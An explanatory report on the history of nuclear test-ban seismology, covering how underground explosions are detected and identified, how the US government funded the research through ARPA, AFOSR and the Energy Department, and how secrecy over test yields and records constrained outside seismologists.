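# Government funding, secrecy and the independence of test-ban seismology

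## What do seismologists do for a nuclear test ban, and what would make them independent?

Test-ban seismology uses earthquake science to find out whether a country has exploded a nuclear device underground. An explosion in rock, like an earthquake, sends out waves that instruments record thousands of kilometres away. In 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear testing. Governments have since relied on a small group of seismologists to judge whether a proposed treaty is checkable and whether a particular tremor was a banned test.

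Other kinds of test are easier to detect. Satellites record the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere, and aircraft and ground stations collect its radioactive debris. Underwater microphones can pick up explosions of a few millionths of a kiloton, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing*. (A kiloton, the usual unit of an explosion's energy or "yield", equals 1,000 tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons.) A device buried deep enough may leave no trace in the air or sea, so distant observers have only the seismic waves to detect it by.

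### Detecting, locating, identifying and sizing

Background noise limits detection, since modern seismometers are sensitive enough for almost anything. Wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic create this noise by shaking the ground. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reproduces the trace of a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton. A group of instruments in Norway recorded the explosion in July 1985 from 3,800 kilometres away, and the signal was about 30 times the noise.

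A signal on one record proves little, though, until seismologists can match it with arrivals at other stations from the same event. In September 1957 the United States fired RAINIER, the first fully contained underground nuclear test, in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan record shows many other signals of about the same size within the same 24 hours.

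Matching arrivals also gives the location. The fastest wave, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's interior as a pulse of compression, much like sound through air, and reaches near stations before far ones. Seismologists use the differences in arrival time to calculate where and how deep the wave began, but they need to know how fast waves travel through the rock in between. In December 1961 the United States set off GNOME, a 3-kiloton explosion about 350 metres down in New Mexico salt. The calculated depth was about 130 kilometres, which would have led seismologists to classify the explosion as an earthquake. Wave speeds in the crust turned out to vary from region to region. Seismologists can correct for that where they have already recorded an event whose position they know, but elsewhere they have to be less confident.

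Seismologists must next tell explosions from earthquakes, a task called discrimination. Most cases are easy. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in too implausible a place to be nuclear tests. Depth is less conclusive for shallow events. Science News describes a tremor in March 2003 near Lop Nor, China's test site, that seemed to originate about six kilometres down, a depth that would be difficult but not impossible to reach by tunnelling.

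For shallow events, seismologists use differences in how explosions and earthquakes produce waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it produces mainly compression. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other, producing strong shear waves (S-waves, which shake the rock sideways) and strong surface waves, which travel along the ground. The classic test therefore compares two magnitudes for the same event: body-wave magnitude (mb), measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms). An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had an Ms of only 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in wave size, so the explosion's surface waves were roughly 150 times smaller. This is an extreme case; in records from Nevada the average difference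 is a factor of about six, which is still enough to tell explosions from earthquakes when both kinds of wave are strong enough to measure.

The comparison can make a mine collapse look like an explosion, as it did in Germany in 1989 and in Russia and the United States in 1995. Seismologists ruled out explosions in all three cases because the ground first moved toward the source, whereas an explosion pushes it away.

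Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion by measuring its magnitude and converting that into kilotons, using a relation drawn from past explosions of known yield. The relation differs between test sites because some rock absorbs more of the energy, a difference known as magnitude bias. The estimate is a range, such as 30 to 50 kilotons for a French test in Algeria in May 1962. In the 1980s US officials often described their estimates of Soviet tests as good to "a factor of two", although most seismologists thought newer methods could reduce this to about 1.5. A factor of two means that when the estimate is 150 kilotons, the true yield lies between 75 and 300 in 95 cases out of 100.

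A country that never exceeds a yield limit can therefore appear to have broken it. If it fires 20 tests at exactly the limit of 150 kilotons, the Office of Technology Assessment calculates a 92 percent chance that at least one will measure 225 kilotons or more.

### Why small events stay in dispute

All of this gets harder as explosions get smaller, and better instruments only partly help, because the world has far more small tremors than large ones. About 25 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, which in most places corresponds to an explosion of less than a kiloton in hard rock. The number grows about tenfold for each unit of magnitude below that. Mines add blasts whose waves resemble those of a nuclear explosion. The surface waves of a small event are also too weak to distinguish from the noise, so seismologists can't use the classic test.

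Nearby stations can sometimes make up for the loss. In 1997 a magnitude 3.5 tremor struck under the Kara Sea, near Russia's former test site on Novaya Zemlya. Its surface waves were too weak to use, but stations within about 1,000 miles had recorded its P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies. The ratio between the two, together with an aftershock, showed that it was an earthquake.

A government that wanted to cheat could also try to weaken the seismic signal. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, proposed exploding the device in a cavity so large that the pressure on its walls would not permanently deform the rock. The rock would spring back, and much weaker waves would leave the site. Latter calculated that this method, which became known as decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the principle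 but showed a smaller reduction. By 1988 the accepted factors were about 70 at low frequencies and only 7 to 10 at high ones.

The hard part of decoupling, or muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, is digging the cavity. In 1962 American planners allowed a year and $3.2 million to dig one for a 100-ton explosion. Richards and Zavales note that by 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment dismissed decoupling as a way to hide explosions above 10 kilotons, but took it seriously at a few kilotons or less, especially if the tester set off a large mining blast at the same time to account for the tremor. In 1988, expert estimates of the smallest explosion that a good network could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons, depending on assumptions about treaty terms, high-frequency data and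 how much certainty was needed.

A recent case lies far below even that range. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 with a magnitude of about 2.75. By the tenfold rule, more than 400 tremors at least that large occur worldwide each day. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026), which runs an international monitoring network from Vienna, answered that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which its system can identify a test, and it could not establish their cause from these data alone. An outside expert told NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that the evidence could neither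 confirm nor rule out a test. China called the accusation groundless.

When seismic records are not enough to settle a question like this, people have to rely on judgment, and some of that judgment is not about seismology. How much undetected cheating a country can tolerate depends on how much it values the treaty and what it thinks of the other side. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without making such a value judgment.

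### What each agreement asked of seismology

In July and August 1958, the Geneva experts had to judge whether a network could detect and identify small underground nuclear explosions, with data from only one, RAINIER. They recommended a system based on a British plan for 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. The plan's author expected it to detect and identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. New American data and the decoupling theory soon weakened that confidence, and nobody built the network.

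In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground testing, largely because governments did not believe that seismologists could verify such a ban. The treaty contains no verification system, seismic or otherwise. According to the National Academies, the nuclear powers relied on "national technical means", meaning what each could observe without entering the other's territory. Testing moved underground, and seismology became, in the words of Los Alamos National Laboratory, "a national security research priority". Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963 for a complete ban.

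In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is easy to detect, but seismologists also had to measure yield well enough to tell a legal test from an illegal one.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, but no network can detect the very smallest. Its defenders answer that monitoring need only ensure that any test small enough to hide is too small to be of military use. The treaty has not entered into force. As of 24 September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But 44 named states must all ratify it, and the United States, China and Russia (which revoked its ratification in 2023) are among those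 whose ratifications are missing. The monitoring network operates anyway, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified by February 2026. On-site inspections, which might settle a case like that of June 2020, cannot take place until the treaty is in force.

### The agencies and the clearance

Three American agencies matter most to the people who do this work. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) pays for research for the Defense Department, and from 1959 it managed Vela Uniform, the programme on detecting underground explosions. The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) operates the government's own detection network, including seismometers around the world, and reports its findings inside the government. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes it as "the intelligence entity that looks for nuclear explosions". The Air Force Office of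 Scientific Research (AFOSR) gives grants for basic research at universities.

Officials from these agencies and academic seismologists know one another well. An Office of Technology Assessment workshop on measuring yields included the director of DARPA's nuclear monitoring office, a division chief from AFTAC, and professors from Columbia and Princeton. Paul Richards, one of the Columbia professors, and Zavales, a Defense Department official, wrote a history of the early negotiations. It acknowledges more than two decades of support from ARPA, AFOSR and an Air Force laboratory, and includes a note that the views are the authors' own.

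A clearance is official permission to see classified information. Executive Order 12968, in the text published by The American Presidency Project, allows access only to people who have been found eligible after a background investigation, have a demonstrated "need-to-know", and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. A cleared seismologist therefore sees only the secret records that a particular task requires. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* explains that the agreement is legally binding and includes a warning that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime. The seismologist may still discuss seismology in public, but may not reveal what the secret records contain, even if they would settle an argument.

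### Four parts of independence

People who call an expert independent may mean one of four things: that the expert's funder has no stake in the answer, that the expert can get the data without a government's permission, that nobody else decides what the expert may say, or that people on different sides believe the result. The fourth differs in kind from the others because it depends on the audience, who may doubt an expert who deserves belief or believe one who doesn't.

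A seismologist can have independent funding, open data and the freedom to publish, and still persuade no one. Suppose a university seismologist's government announces that a magnitude 3 tremor near a rival's old test site was a nuclear explosion, but she thinks it was an earthquake. A private foundation pays for her research, the nearest stations publish their records, and she holds no security clearance and needs no one's permission to publish. Officials at home may still dismiss her as a campaigner for the treaty, and a third country may ignore her because of her nationality.

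The air force might fund a seismologist whom all sides trust, perhaps because she has been right before. If she still works from open records and publishes what she likes, only the funding raises doubts about her independence. How much it matters depends on whether the air force would stop funding her over an unwelcome finding, and on whether she believes it would.

Suppose instead that she has the foundation's money again, but the best record of the tremor comes from a classified station. Without a clearance, she has to work from poorer data, and any official can tell her that she would think differently if she had seen the rest. If she gets a clearance and the government agrees that she needs to know, she can see the secret record. But if it changes her mind, she isn't allowed to tell her colleagues what was in it.

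## Who paid for research on detecting nuclear explosions?

An American seismologist who studied underground explosions in the 1960s probably had Defense Department money. Even before Vela Uniform, in the early 1950s, the department paid for new seismographs at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, according to *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014). Scientists used them both to study the structure of the Earth and to detect bomb tests. The department's funding grew much larger after 1959.

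### Why the Pentagon got the job

American tests in the autumn of 1958 undercut the Geneva experts' plan. On 28 December James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to study underground detection. The panel called for an intensive research programme. In April 1959 Killian met the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the deputy secretary of defense, and they chose the Defense Department to run it.

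The Defense Department seemed an odd choice because it was the customer for the weapons that a ban would stop the country from testing. But the obvious alternative, the Atomic Energy Commission, built those weapons. Richard J. Barber Associates, consultants whom ARPA commissioned to write its history, reported in 1975 that Lewis Strauss and others at the commission bitterly opposed any restriction on testing, so giving it the research was out of the question. Herbert York, who was the Pentagon's director of research in 1959, told the consultants that he and George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, had personally kept the testing moratorium of 1959 and 1960 in place by rebutting other people's arguments for ending it. He admitted that he might be boasting. Still, ARPA answered to York, so placing the research in the Pentagon in 1959 gave it some protection from opponents of a ban, though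 only as long as someone with his views held his job.

The secretary of defense assigned the work to ARPA on 2 September 1959. A few weeks later ARPA signed Order 102, which paid the Air Force for research on monitoring nuclear tests. AFTAC had already drafted the research proposals. Kistiakowsky told the agencies that Eisenhower wanted them to improve detection, not just define its technical limits. The State Department added that the president wanted an open programme whose results the Soviets could see.

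ARPA's first assignment had seven parts. It was to equip a worldwide network of standard seismograph stations, pay for research on detecting underground tests, and try out the kind of station that the Geneva experts had recommended. It was also to set off nuclear and chemical explosions underground to learn what their signals looked like, run an information centre, support the negotiators, and study how inspectors might search a suspicious site.

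### How much ARPA spent

Eisenhower announced a large expansion in May 1960. In *Vela Uniform*, Charles Bates (1961) reported that the programme had begun at $10 million in the previous fiscal year and was now spending at a rate of about $66 million a year. He described it as then the largest US research effort on the solid Earth.

The best long series of figures is in an appendix to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The council puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, including the large cost of building and running groups of seismometers. Three years of spending at the rate Bates gave would almost reach that total. Either the rate did not last or the council counted fewer activities. Bates was describing a programme that also included experimental nuclear explosions and on-site inspection.

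Test detection was a large part of ARPA's budget in these years. Stephen Lukasik, who joined in 1966 to run the detection programme and later became the agency's director, recalled in DARPA's *Dr. Steven Lukasik* (2007) that it received $50 million of the agency's $250 million. The programme then included satellites as well as seismology.

The council lists ARPA's annual budgets for seismic research and array development from 1970 onwards, excluding AFTAC's operations. Dividing these budgets by the Barber history's figures for ARPA's total programme shows how fast their share fell.

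| Fiscal year | Seismic research | All of ARPA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $31 million | $216 million | 14% |
| 1972 | $19 million | $212 million | 9% |
| 1975 | $9 million | $202 million | 4% |

The seismic budget fell to a low of $8 million in 1979, climbed back to $18 million in 1982 and 1983, and stood at $16 million in 1987. The council did not adjust these figures for inflation, so they overstate the recovery. US consumer prices in 1983 were about two and a half times their 1970 level, so $18 million in 1983 was worth roughly $7 million in 1970 dollars.

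The shares for the early 1970s may also be too high. The Barber history puts Vela's funding at $12.8 million in 1971 and about $10 million in 1972, while the council gives $20 million and $19 million. The lower figures would make the shares about 6 and 5 percent. Neither document explains the difference. ARPA's nuclear monitoring office also paid for work that had little to do with test bans, such as submarine detection, and the council may have counted some of that.

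Until 1983 ARPA gave universities about $6 million a year, and AFOSR added roughly half a million. If the $6 million held steady, universities received about a fifth of ARPA's seismic budget in 1970 and three-quarters of it in 1979. Most of the cuts between those years would then have fallen on equipment and contractors, and university seismologists might have noticed little change apart from inflation.

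The programme nearly ended. By the early 1970s, according to the Barber history, senior Pentagon research officials regarded Vela as a tax that ARPA paid every year to keep supporters of a test ban happy, and ARPA planned to wind it up in fiscal 1974. Senator Clifford Case of New Jersey, who had accused ARPA of playing down progress in seismology, proposed moving the programme to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. His supporters said the Defense Department had a conflict of interest, because it controlled the research that could make a ban possible while arguing that the military needed to keep testing.

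The disarmament agency did not want the programme. Vela's $10 million was about as large as the agency's entire budget, and its officials thought they could neither manage the research nor defend its funding. The Pentagon promised in writing to continue the work, and in May 1972 the Senate rejected Case's amendment by 45 votes to 33. The Barber history concludes that Vela survived because of the controversy, but the council's figures show that it received less money for the rest of the decade.

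### Was it most of the money?

The Defense Department very likely paid for most explosion seismology in the 1960s and 1970s, as people often say, but its exact share can't be calculated from the budgets above. The National Research Council counted money for test monitoring and gave no totals for what the National Science Foundation, the Geological Survey or the Atomic Energy Commission spent on related seismology. The commission's spending could change the share considerably, since it took part in Vela and made the nuclear devices that the programme's experiments required.

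The other evidence comes from seismologists' recollections. In *Charles Archambeau*, an interview by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth (1998), Archambeau, who worked on test detection from the early 1960s, described Vela as a major source of money for the field. He said that oil companies were not paying to educate scientists and that the National Science Foundation provided more money only after the 1964 Alaska earthquake. His account supports saying "most" for the early years at the leading departments, but it is weaker evidence for the 1980s, when he said the foundation's support peaked.

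### How a seismologist got a contract

In 1961 Bates was inviting unsolicited proposals from companies and non-profit bodies, American or foreign. The agencies also published requests for proposals in a government business newspaper and sent some directly to places such as the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Archambeau told Barth that these requests were long lists of broad subjects, such as how earthquakes and explosions generate waves, the structure of the Earth, and ways of processing signals. Researchers chose the subjects that suited them and wrote proposals to fit.

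A panel of other seismologists then ranked the proposals while the agency's contract manager listened and moderated. The panelists were applying for the same kind of money and could tell when a colleague had stretched a pet project to match the list. The field was so small that applicants usually knew who was on each panel. Archambeau said they chose where to apply partly by how much money was available and how many of their rivals would be judging. He could not remember any agency rejecting a Caltech proposal outright, although some were returned for changes.

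The agency a seismologist approached also mattered. William Best of AFOSR was responsible for getting basic research done at universities and technology companies, and he took pride in paying for young people's education. Carl Romney of AFTAC, who needed to improve a detection network, paid mainly for industrial work and systems development. Norman Haskell, at an Air Force laboratory, was a respected scientist but had little money to give.

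Archambeau was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier and had since quarrelled with AFTAC, so his harsher judgments of Romney need to be read with care. His account of the procedure is easier to accept, because it doesn't flatter the university scientists either. He describes a military funder that set the list of subjects but left much of the choosing to a small circle of its own contractors.

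### What the money bought

Most of the money went on equipment. The largest item to cause an argument was the Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA), which ARPA built in Montana in the mid-1960s. An array is a group of seismometers whose records are combined by computer. The computer shifts the records in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up on all of them, then adds them together. With *N* instruments, the signal grows by a factor of *N*, while random noise partly cancels and grows only by √*N*. The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves by √*N*, so a hundred seismometers should give a tenfold improvement.

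That calculation assumes that the wave looks the same at every instrument. Robert Frosch, who ran ARPA's test detection office, knew arrays from underwater acoustics, and seawater is much more uniform than rock. Archambeau said that university seismologists expected the Earth's crust to distort the waves differently across so wide an area, which would spoil the addition. He thought LASA was a wasteful way to learn what a much cheaper array could have shown. Romney also opposed it, in Archambeau's view to protect his own programme. The Barber history calls LASA the closest ARPA came to a complete technical answer to the test-ban problem, but says it failed as one. Array processing itself did prove useful, as even Archambeau agreed. In 1967 Lukasik was in Scandinavia negotiating for another array, and the National Research Council lists the Norwegian one, NORSAR, among the programme's main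 expenses.

The worldwide standardized network was less risky. Before it, seismologists had to compare records from instruments of many designs, often poorly calibrated, and the owners seldom shared the records. ARPA paid the US Coast and Geodetic Survey to install identical sets of six seismographs and an accurate clock at stations around the world. The first station began operating in New Mexico in October 1961, and by the end of 1967 there were 117. Each station sent its paper records to a central office, which copied them onto film and sold the copies to anyone at a nominal price. None of the stations was in the Soviet bloc, China or France, so the network was most useful for studying how earthquakes behave and how seismic waves travel through the Earth.

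ARPA treated the network as a one-time purchase rather than a permanent duty, and stopped paying for it in fiscal 1967. Seismologists everywhere had come to rely on its records, but no civilian agency had a budget ready, and Congress could not agree on a plan to move the cost to the Commerce Department. Other agencies helped buy photographic supplies, but routine maintenance and training stopped. The Geological Survey took over in 1973 and kept the network going on a smaller budget until 1996.

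Vela also paid for students' training. Archambeau came from a poor mining family and entered Caltech in 1959 in one of its largest classes of geophysics students. He told Barth that most of them could not have afforded to be there on their own. Defense contracts supported them as research associates, and they worked on problems that interested the Defense Department and the CIA. They used to joke that without Vela none of them would get a degree. Archambeau also borrowed money from the company that held the contract for Vela's data centre in Virginia, on the understanding that he would work for the company afterwards, which he did. Several of his contemporaries became leading seismologists and trained students of their own.

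He did not think all the money was well spent. He said one contract of about $2 million went to Caltech's Frank Press because of Press's reputation and paid for little more than storing data.

### Congress moves the university money

After 1983 ARPA spent a growing share of its seismic budget on new arrays and a computer centre near Washington. The centre later became the prototype of the International Data Centre, which processes records from the test-ban treaty's monitoring network. University research shrank as this work expanded.

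In fiscal 1988, Congress began raising ARPA's nuclear monitoring budget above the Pentagon's request, by about $4 million that year, $15 million the next and $11.5 million in 1990. Part of the increase was for the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS), a consortium of 72 universities and research laboratories that was installing stations in the Soviet Union. Congress did not set the consortium's funding in law, so ARPA decided how much it got. GAO's *Funding of the U.S./U.S.S.R. Joint Seismic Program* (1991), an audit for the armed services committees, found that the Soviet programme received $1.04 million in 1988, $4.69 million in 1989 and $7.5 million in 1990.

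In 1990, IRIS and ARPA quarrelled over money and equipment. IRIS had asked for $9.6 million, about half of it for equipment. ARPA offered $3.8 million and said that it would buy the equipment itself, of a type that IRIS officials did not like. The universities therefore had no control over the amount of funding or the choice of instruments. GAO judged that ARPA's equipment could supply the same data. It found no basis for saying that ARPA had given too little in any of the three years, and by its account ARPA had respected the wishes of Congress. But IRIS had complained to Congress, which moved the programme to AFOSR from fiscal 1991, with $7 million for the first year.

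Congress also took money from ARPA in 1990 to set up a broader programme of university research under AFOSR, which ran from 1991 to 1996. AFOSR announced the subjects it wanted proposals on, and other scientists judged the quality of each proposal. AFTAC and ARPA then reviewed its relevance to their work, and AFOSR weighed both reviews when deciding what to fund. A well-designed study could therefore be rejected because AFTAC had no use for it. Discrimination and locating events had high priority, followed by estimating magnitude, while detection had low priority.

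From 1993 to 1996 the programme awarded about $3.3 million a year. The National Research Council credits it with bringing universities back into research on test monitoring, through 57 grants and contracts. But its funding was uncertain from year to year, and many leading seismologists chose not to apply, which suggests that some of them no longer needed the money.

### From Defense to Energy

In April 1994 the Defense Department agreed to transfer responsibility for applied seismological research to the Energy Department, the eventual successor to the Atomic Energy Commission. Rongsong Jih writes in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) that, under the agreement, the Energy Department would build up a programme at its national laboratories and continue supporting universities and companies through open competition.

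In fiscal 1995 the Air Force's Phillips Laboratory managed a shared fund of $11.3 million for outside research, of which the Energy Department contributed $3.67 million, or about a third. In 1996 the department contributed $4.4 million of $9.74 million, or 45 percent. For this fund, at least, the share from defence agencies is known, and it was about 61 percent in the first year and 53 percent in the second. The Energy Department then almost stopped contributing. Its own test-ban research budget for 1997 was $69.6 million, including $11.6 million for seismic methods, and it divided the money among four national laboratories.

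The Defense Department reorganised that year. ARPA left the field after 37 years, and a new Nuclear Treaty Program Office took over its budget along with those of AFOSR and the Phillips Laboratory. The office had $29.1 million and planned to spend $20.3 million on developing the International Data Centre and $8.8 million on peer-reviewed outside research, including $7.1 million for seismology. Outside researchers had been receiving about $12 million a year, so the National Research Council called this a major decrease, especially as the smaller sum had to cover more kinds of monitoring.

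National laboratories were now receiving more money for seismic research than outside researchers could compete for. Some of the Energy Department's laboratories also design American nuclear weapons, so funding them was an awkward response to the complaint that Senator Case's supporters made in 1972.

### Who pays now

The Energy Department still pays for much of the work, and it has returned to funding universities. According to the UAF Geophysical Institute's *UAF receives funding to enhance nuclear proliferation detection*, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration has awarded $50 million over five years to two university groups. Georgia Tech leads one, with 12 members, and the University of Tennessee leads the other, with 15. The award averages $10 million a year shared among 27 universities, and not all of it is for seismology, since the groups will also look for signs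 of activities such as running a reactor. At the University of Alaska Fairbanks it will support two graduate students for five years each. David Fee, who directs a monitoring centre there, said that a doctorate usually depends on several grants in a row. The university says the award fits the government's aim of training young scientists for the national laboratories, an aim that would have been familiar to students of Archambeau's generation.

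The Defense Department never entirely stopped funding this research. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which absorbed the Phillips Laboratory, manages research contracts in the field. In October 2018 the Pentagon named the University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF) Geophysical Institute as a research centre for detecting nuclear explosions, which allows the department to fund it for years at a time without competition. The institute's *Geophysical Institute eligible for long-term defense research funding* values the first five-year contract at up to $46.7 million, after nearly $50 million in defence contracts since 2008. Such a contract gives the institute more security than the AFOSR grants of the 1990s did, but it also ties much of the institute's income to one customer.

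A smaller programme at the State Department has paid for studies of how seismic waves travel through particular regions, which seismologists need to locate and measure events there. Jih, who works on the programme, says its seismic research peaked between 2018 and 2021. In 2024 he said the department was looking for a way to sustain the work while money was short. In June 2025 the Seismological Society of America, in *Protecting Lives, Infrastructure and Country* (2025), urged Congress to support seismic research and monitoring at federal agencies, national laboratories and universities, arguing that this work helps protect the nation.

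## What was kept secret, and who was cleared to see it?

The Defense Department paid for both secret and open seismology. According to the National Academies, the United States set up classified and unclassified systems for recording underground explosions after the Berkner panel reported in 1959. AFTAC ran the classified network, and university scientists worked with the unclassified records. Both groups could study the same tremor, but only AFTAC could see all the records of it.

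### What was open and what was secret

Many records were open. Anyone could buy film copies from the worldwide standardized network, and ARPA's large array in Montana was unclassified too, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Harry Sonnemann* (1998). Sonnemann, an engineer, also worked on a secret array of underwater acoustic instruments. AFTAC's records stayed inside the government. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes the capabilities of the American national system, which includes AFTAC's network, as "primarily classified", whereas every member state can see the data from the international network.

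The government also withheld the yields of many American tests. Seismologists needed them to work out the relation between magnitude and yield, which has the form

mb = A + B log *q* + bias correction

where *q* is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants that come from tests of known yield, and the last term corrects for magnitude bias. The United States classified its own values of A and B, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*.

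An outsider could try to work out A and B from whatever yields the government had released. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002) lists many of them. These are the main batches for underground tests in Nevada:

| Year of release | Number of tests | When fired | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 12 | 1961–1962 | 0.43 to 48 kilotons |
| 1969 | 9 | 1966–1968 | 16 kilotons to 1.2 megatons |
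| 1973 | 7 | 1962–1973 | 15 to 250 kilotons |
| 1988 | 5 | 1979–1986 | 119 to 143 kilotons |
| 1994 | 20 | 1961–1986 | 0.15 to 39 kilotons |

According to the entries for 1962, the release was meant to help seismologists study how well they could detect tests. Later releases were irregular. Between 1977 and 1987, when the argument over Soviet yields was at its height, the list shows no release of an exact yield for a Nevada weapons test, although the department warns that the list is incomplete. For many tests, outsiders had only a yield range. From March 1976 the government used three ranges (under 20 kilotons, under 150, and 20 to 150), which are too coarse to fit a useful line to.

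In 1987, however, Evernden and Marsh wrote that outsiders could accurately estimate the relation between magnitude and yield in Nevada from the exact yields already released. Secrecy about other American yields therefore made this work harder but didn't prevent it. Outsiders still couldn't find out whether the government used the same values of A and B in that relation, or how officials adjusted them for a Soviet test site.

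Some American tests were missing from the public list. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 secret underground tests fired between 1963 and 1990, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993). Secrecy also covered some explosions that had no military purpose. The Plowshare programme tested nuclear explosives for digging and for producing natural gas, and fired its last in May 1973. Eleven of its yields stayed secret until December 1997, according to the Department of Energy's *Historical Publications*. Their release made the yields of all 27 Plowshare tests public, the Nevada National Security Site (2023) notes.

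American estimates of Soviet test yields were secret intelligence. In 1988 Moscow gave Washington the actual yields of five past tests, and the two countries measured a sixth Soviet explosion together. Van der Vink and Paine write that Washington refused to publish the six yields even though Moscow had agreed to it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (an environmental group) and a lawyers' group sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. A former American negotiator declared that the two sides had never agreed to release them.

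The Energy Department argued that the evidence of Soviet consent was hearsay, and that it could not be forced to disclose what it knew of Moscow's position because that would reveal confidential diplomacy. The judge thought that if Moscow had already consented, there was nothing left to negotiate, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up. By then a Soviet journal had printed the yields of many other Soviet explosions. The United States had released the yields of five of its own tests in the year of the exchange, so it was more open about these than about Soviet tests.

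Reports by advisory panels were often secret too. In 1958 a panel studied for the National Security Council what a halt to testing would mean. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Lay (1958) explained that because the report was sensitive, copies had gone only to the State Department and the agencies represented on the panel. Other regular members of the council could read a copy in Lay's office. The government sometimes published conclusions it wanted known. In January 1959 the White House announced what a panel of seismologists had concluded from the autumn 1958 tests, whose results undercut the Geneva plan.

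### The reasons for secrecy

The oldest reason for secrecy was to protect weapon designs. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons until an authority releases the data. Knowing a test's yield can help a rival judge how well a design works, especially if the rival already knows something about the device. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) notes that the Energy and Defense departments had agreed in a policy review to keep test yields classified.

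The government also wanted to hide the scale of its test programme. According to The Independent's *Secret US nuclear tests*, O'Leary said the government concealed the 204 tests chiefly to keep Moscow from knowing about them. That is a sensible reason for hiding very small explosions but a poor one for hiding larger ones, since the Soviet Union had its own seismometers and knew where the Nevada test site was.

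AFTAC had a better case for protecting its monitoring methods. If a government planning a hidden test knew where the stations were and how small a signal each could detect, it could choose a place and a yield that the network would probably miss. But this argument applies mainly to records of foreign explosions from stations still in use, and it weakens as stations close and better instruments replace old ones.

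Old records of American tests have nevertheless been slow to reach the public, partly for practical reasons. Sandia National Laboratories had records from the 1960s to the 1980s on analogue magnetic tape. *Progress on digitization and recovery of historical U.S. nuclear test seismic data* (Young and Fleigle, 2025) reports that Sandia released the first calibrated set, from 20 tests, in late 2023 and is recovering 27 more. In the same year the managers of a Defense Department archive began letting outside users apply for access. The archive holds more than 84,000 records from 821 explosions, according to Legacy Seismograms' *WFNE nuclear data repository now open for users’ access*.

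Officials could also keep information secret out of habit. The Energy Department published its list of declassification decisions every year until 2002, when it marked the new edition for official use only. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* explains that the public got that edition only because the federation requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

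### Inside AFTAC, cleared, or outside

Officials inside AFTAC could check the most. They could compare the agency's records with open ones and, if their jobs required it, with secret American yields and other intelligence. They could not publish anything classified unless the government released it first, and they had to give secret evidence to Congress in closed session. Secrecy also limited the credit they could receive. Patrick Space Force Base's *Vindication comes to scientist 60 years later* praises Carl Romney, for many years the Defense Department's leading specialist in seismic detection, for locating a secret Soviet thermonuclear explosion to within 10 kilometres. He calculated the location from the arrival times of seismic waves and low-frequency sound.

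A cleared outside adviser could compare AFTAC's methods with university research, within the limits of his clearance, and could publish work based on open data. If he found a fault in the secret work and wanted to tell Congress, the most important part might have to stay secret. He could still take a public position on a treaty. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia seismologist, helped negotiate the 1974 treaty in Moscow and advised the government for decades, according to a Publishers Weekly review of his memoir, *Silencing the Bomb*. He also supported a complete test ban.

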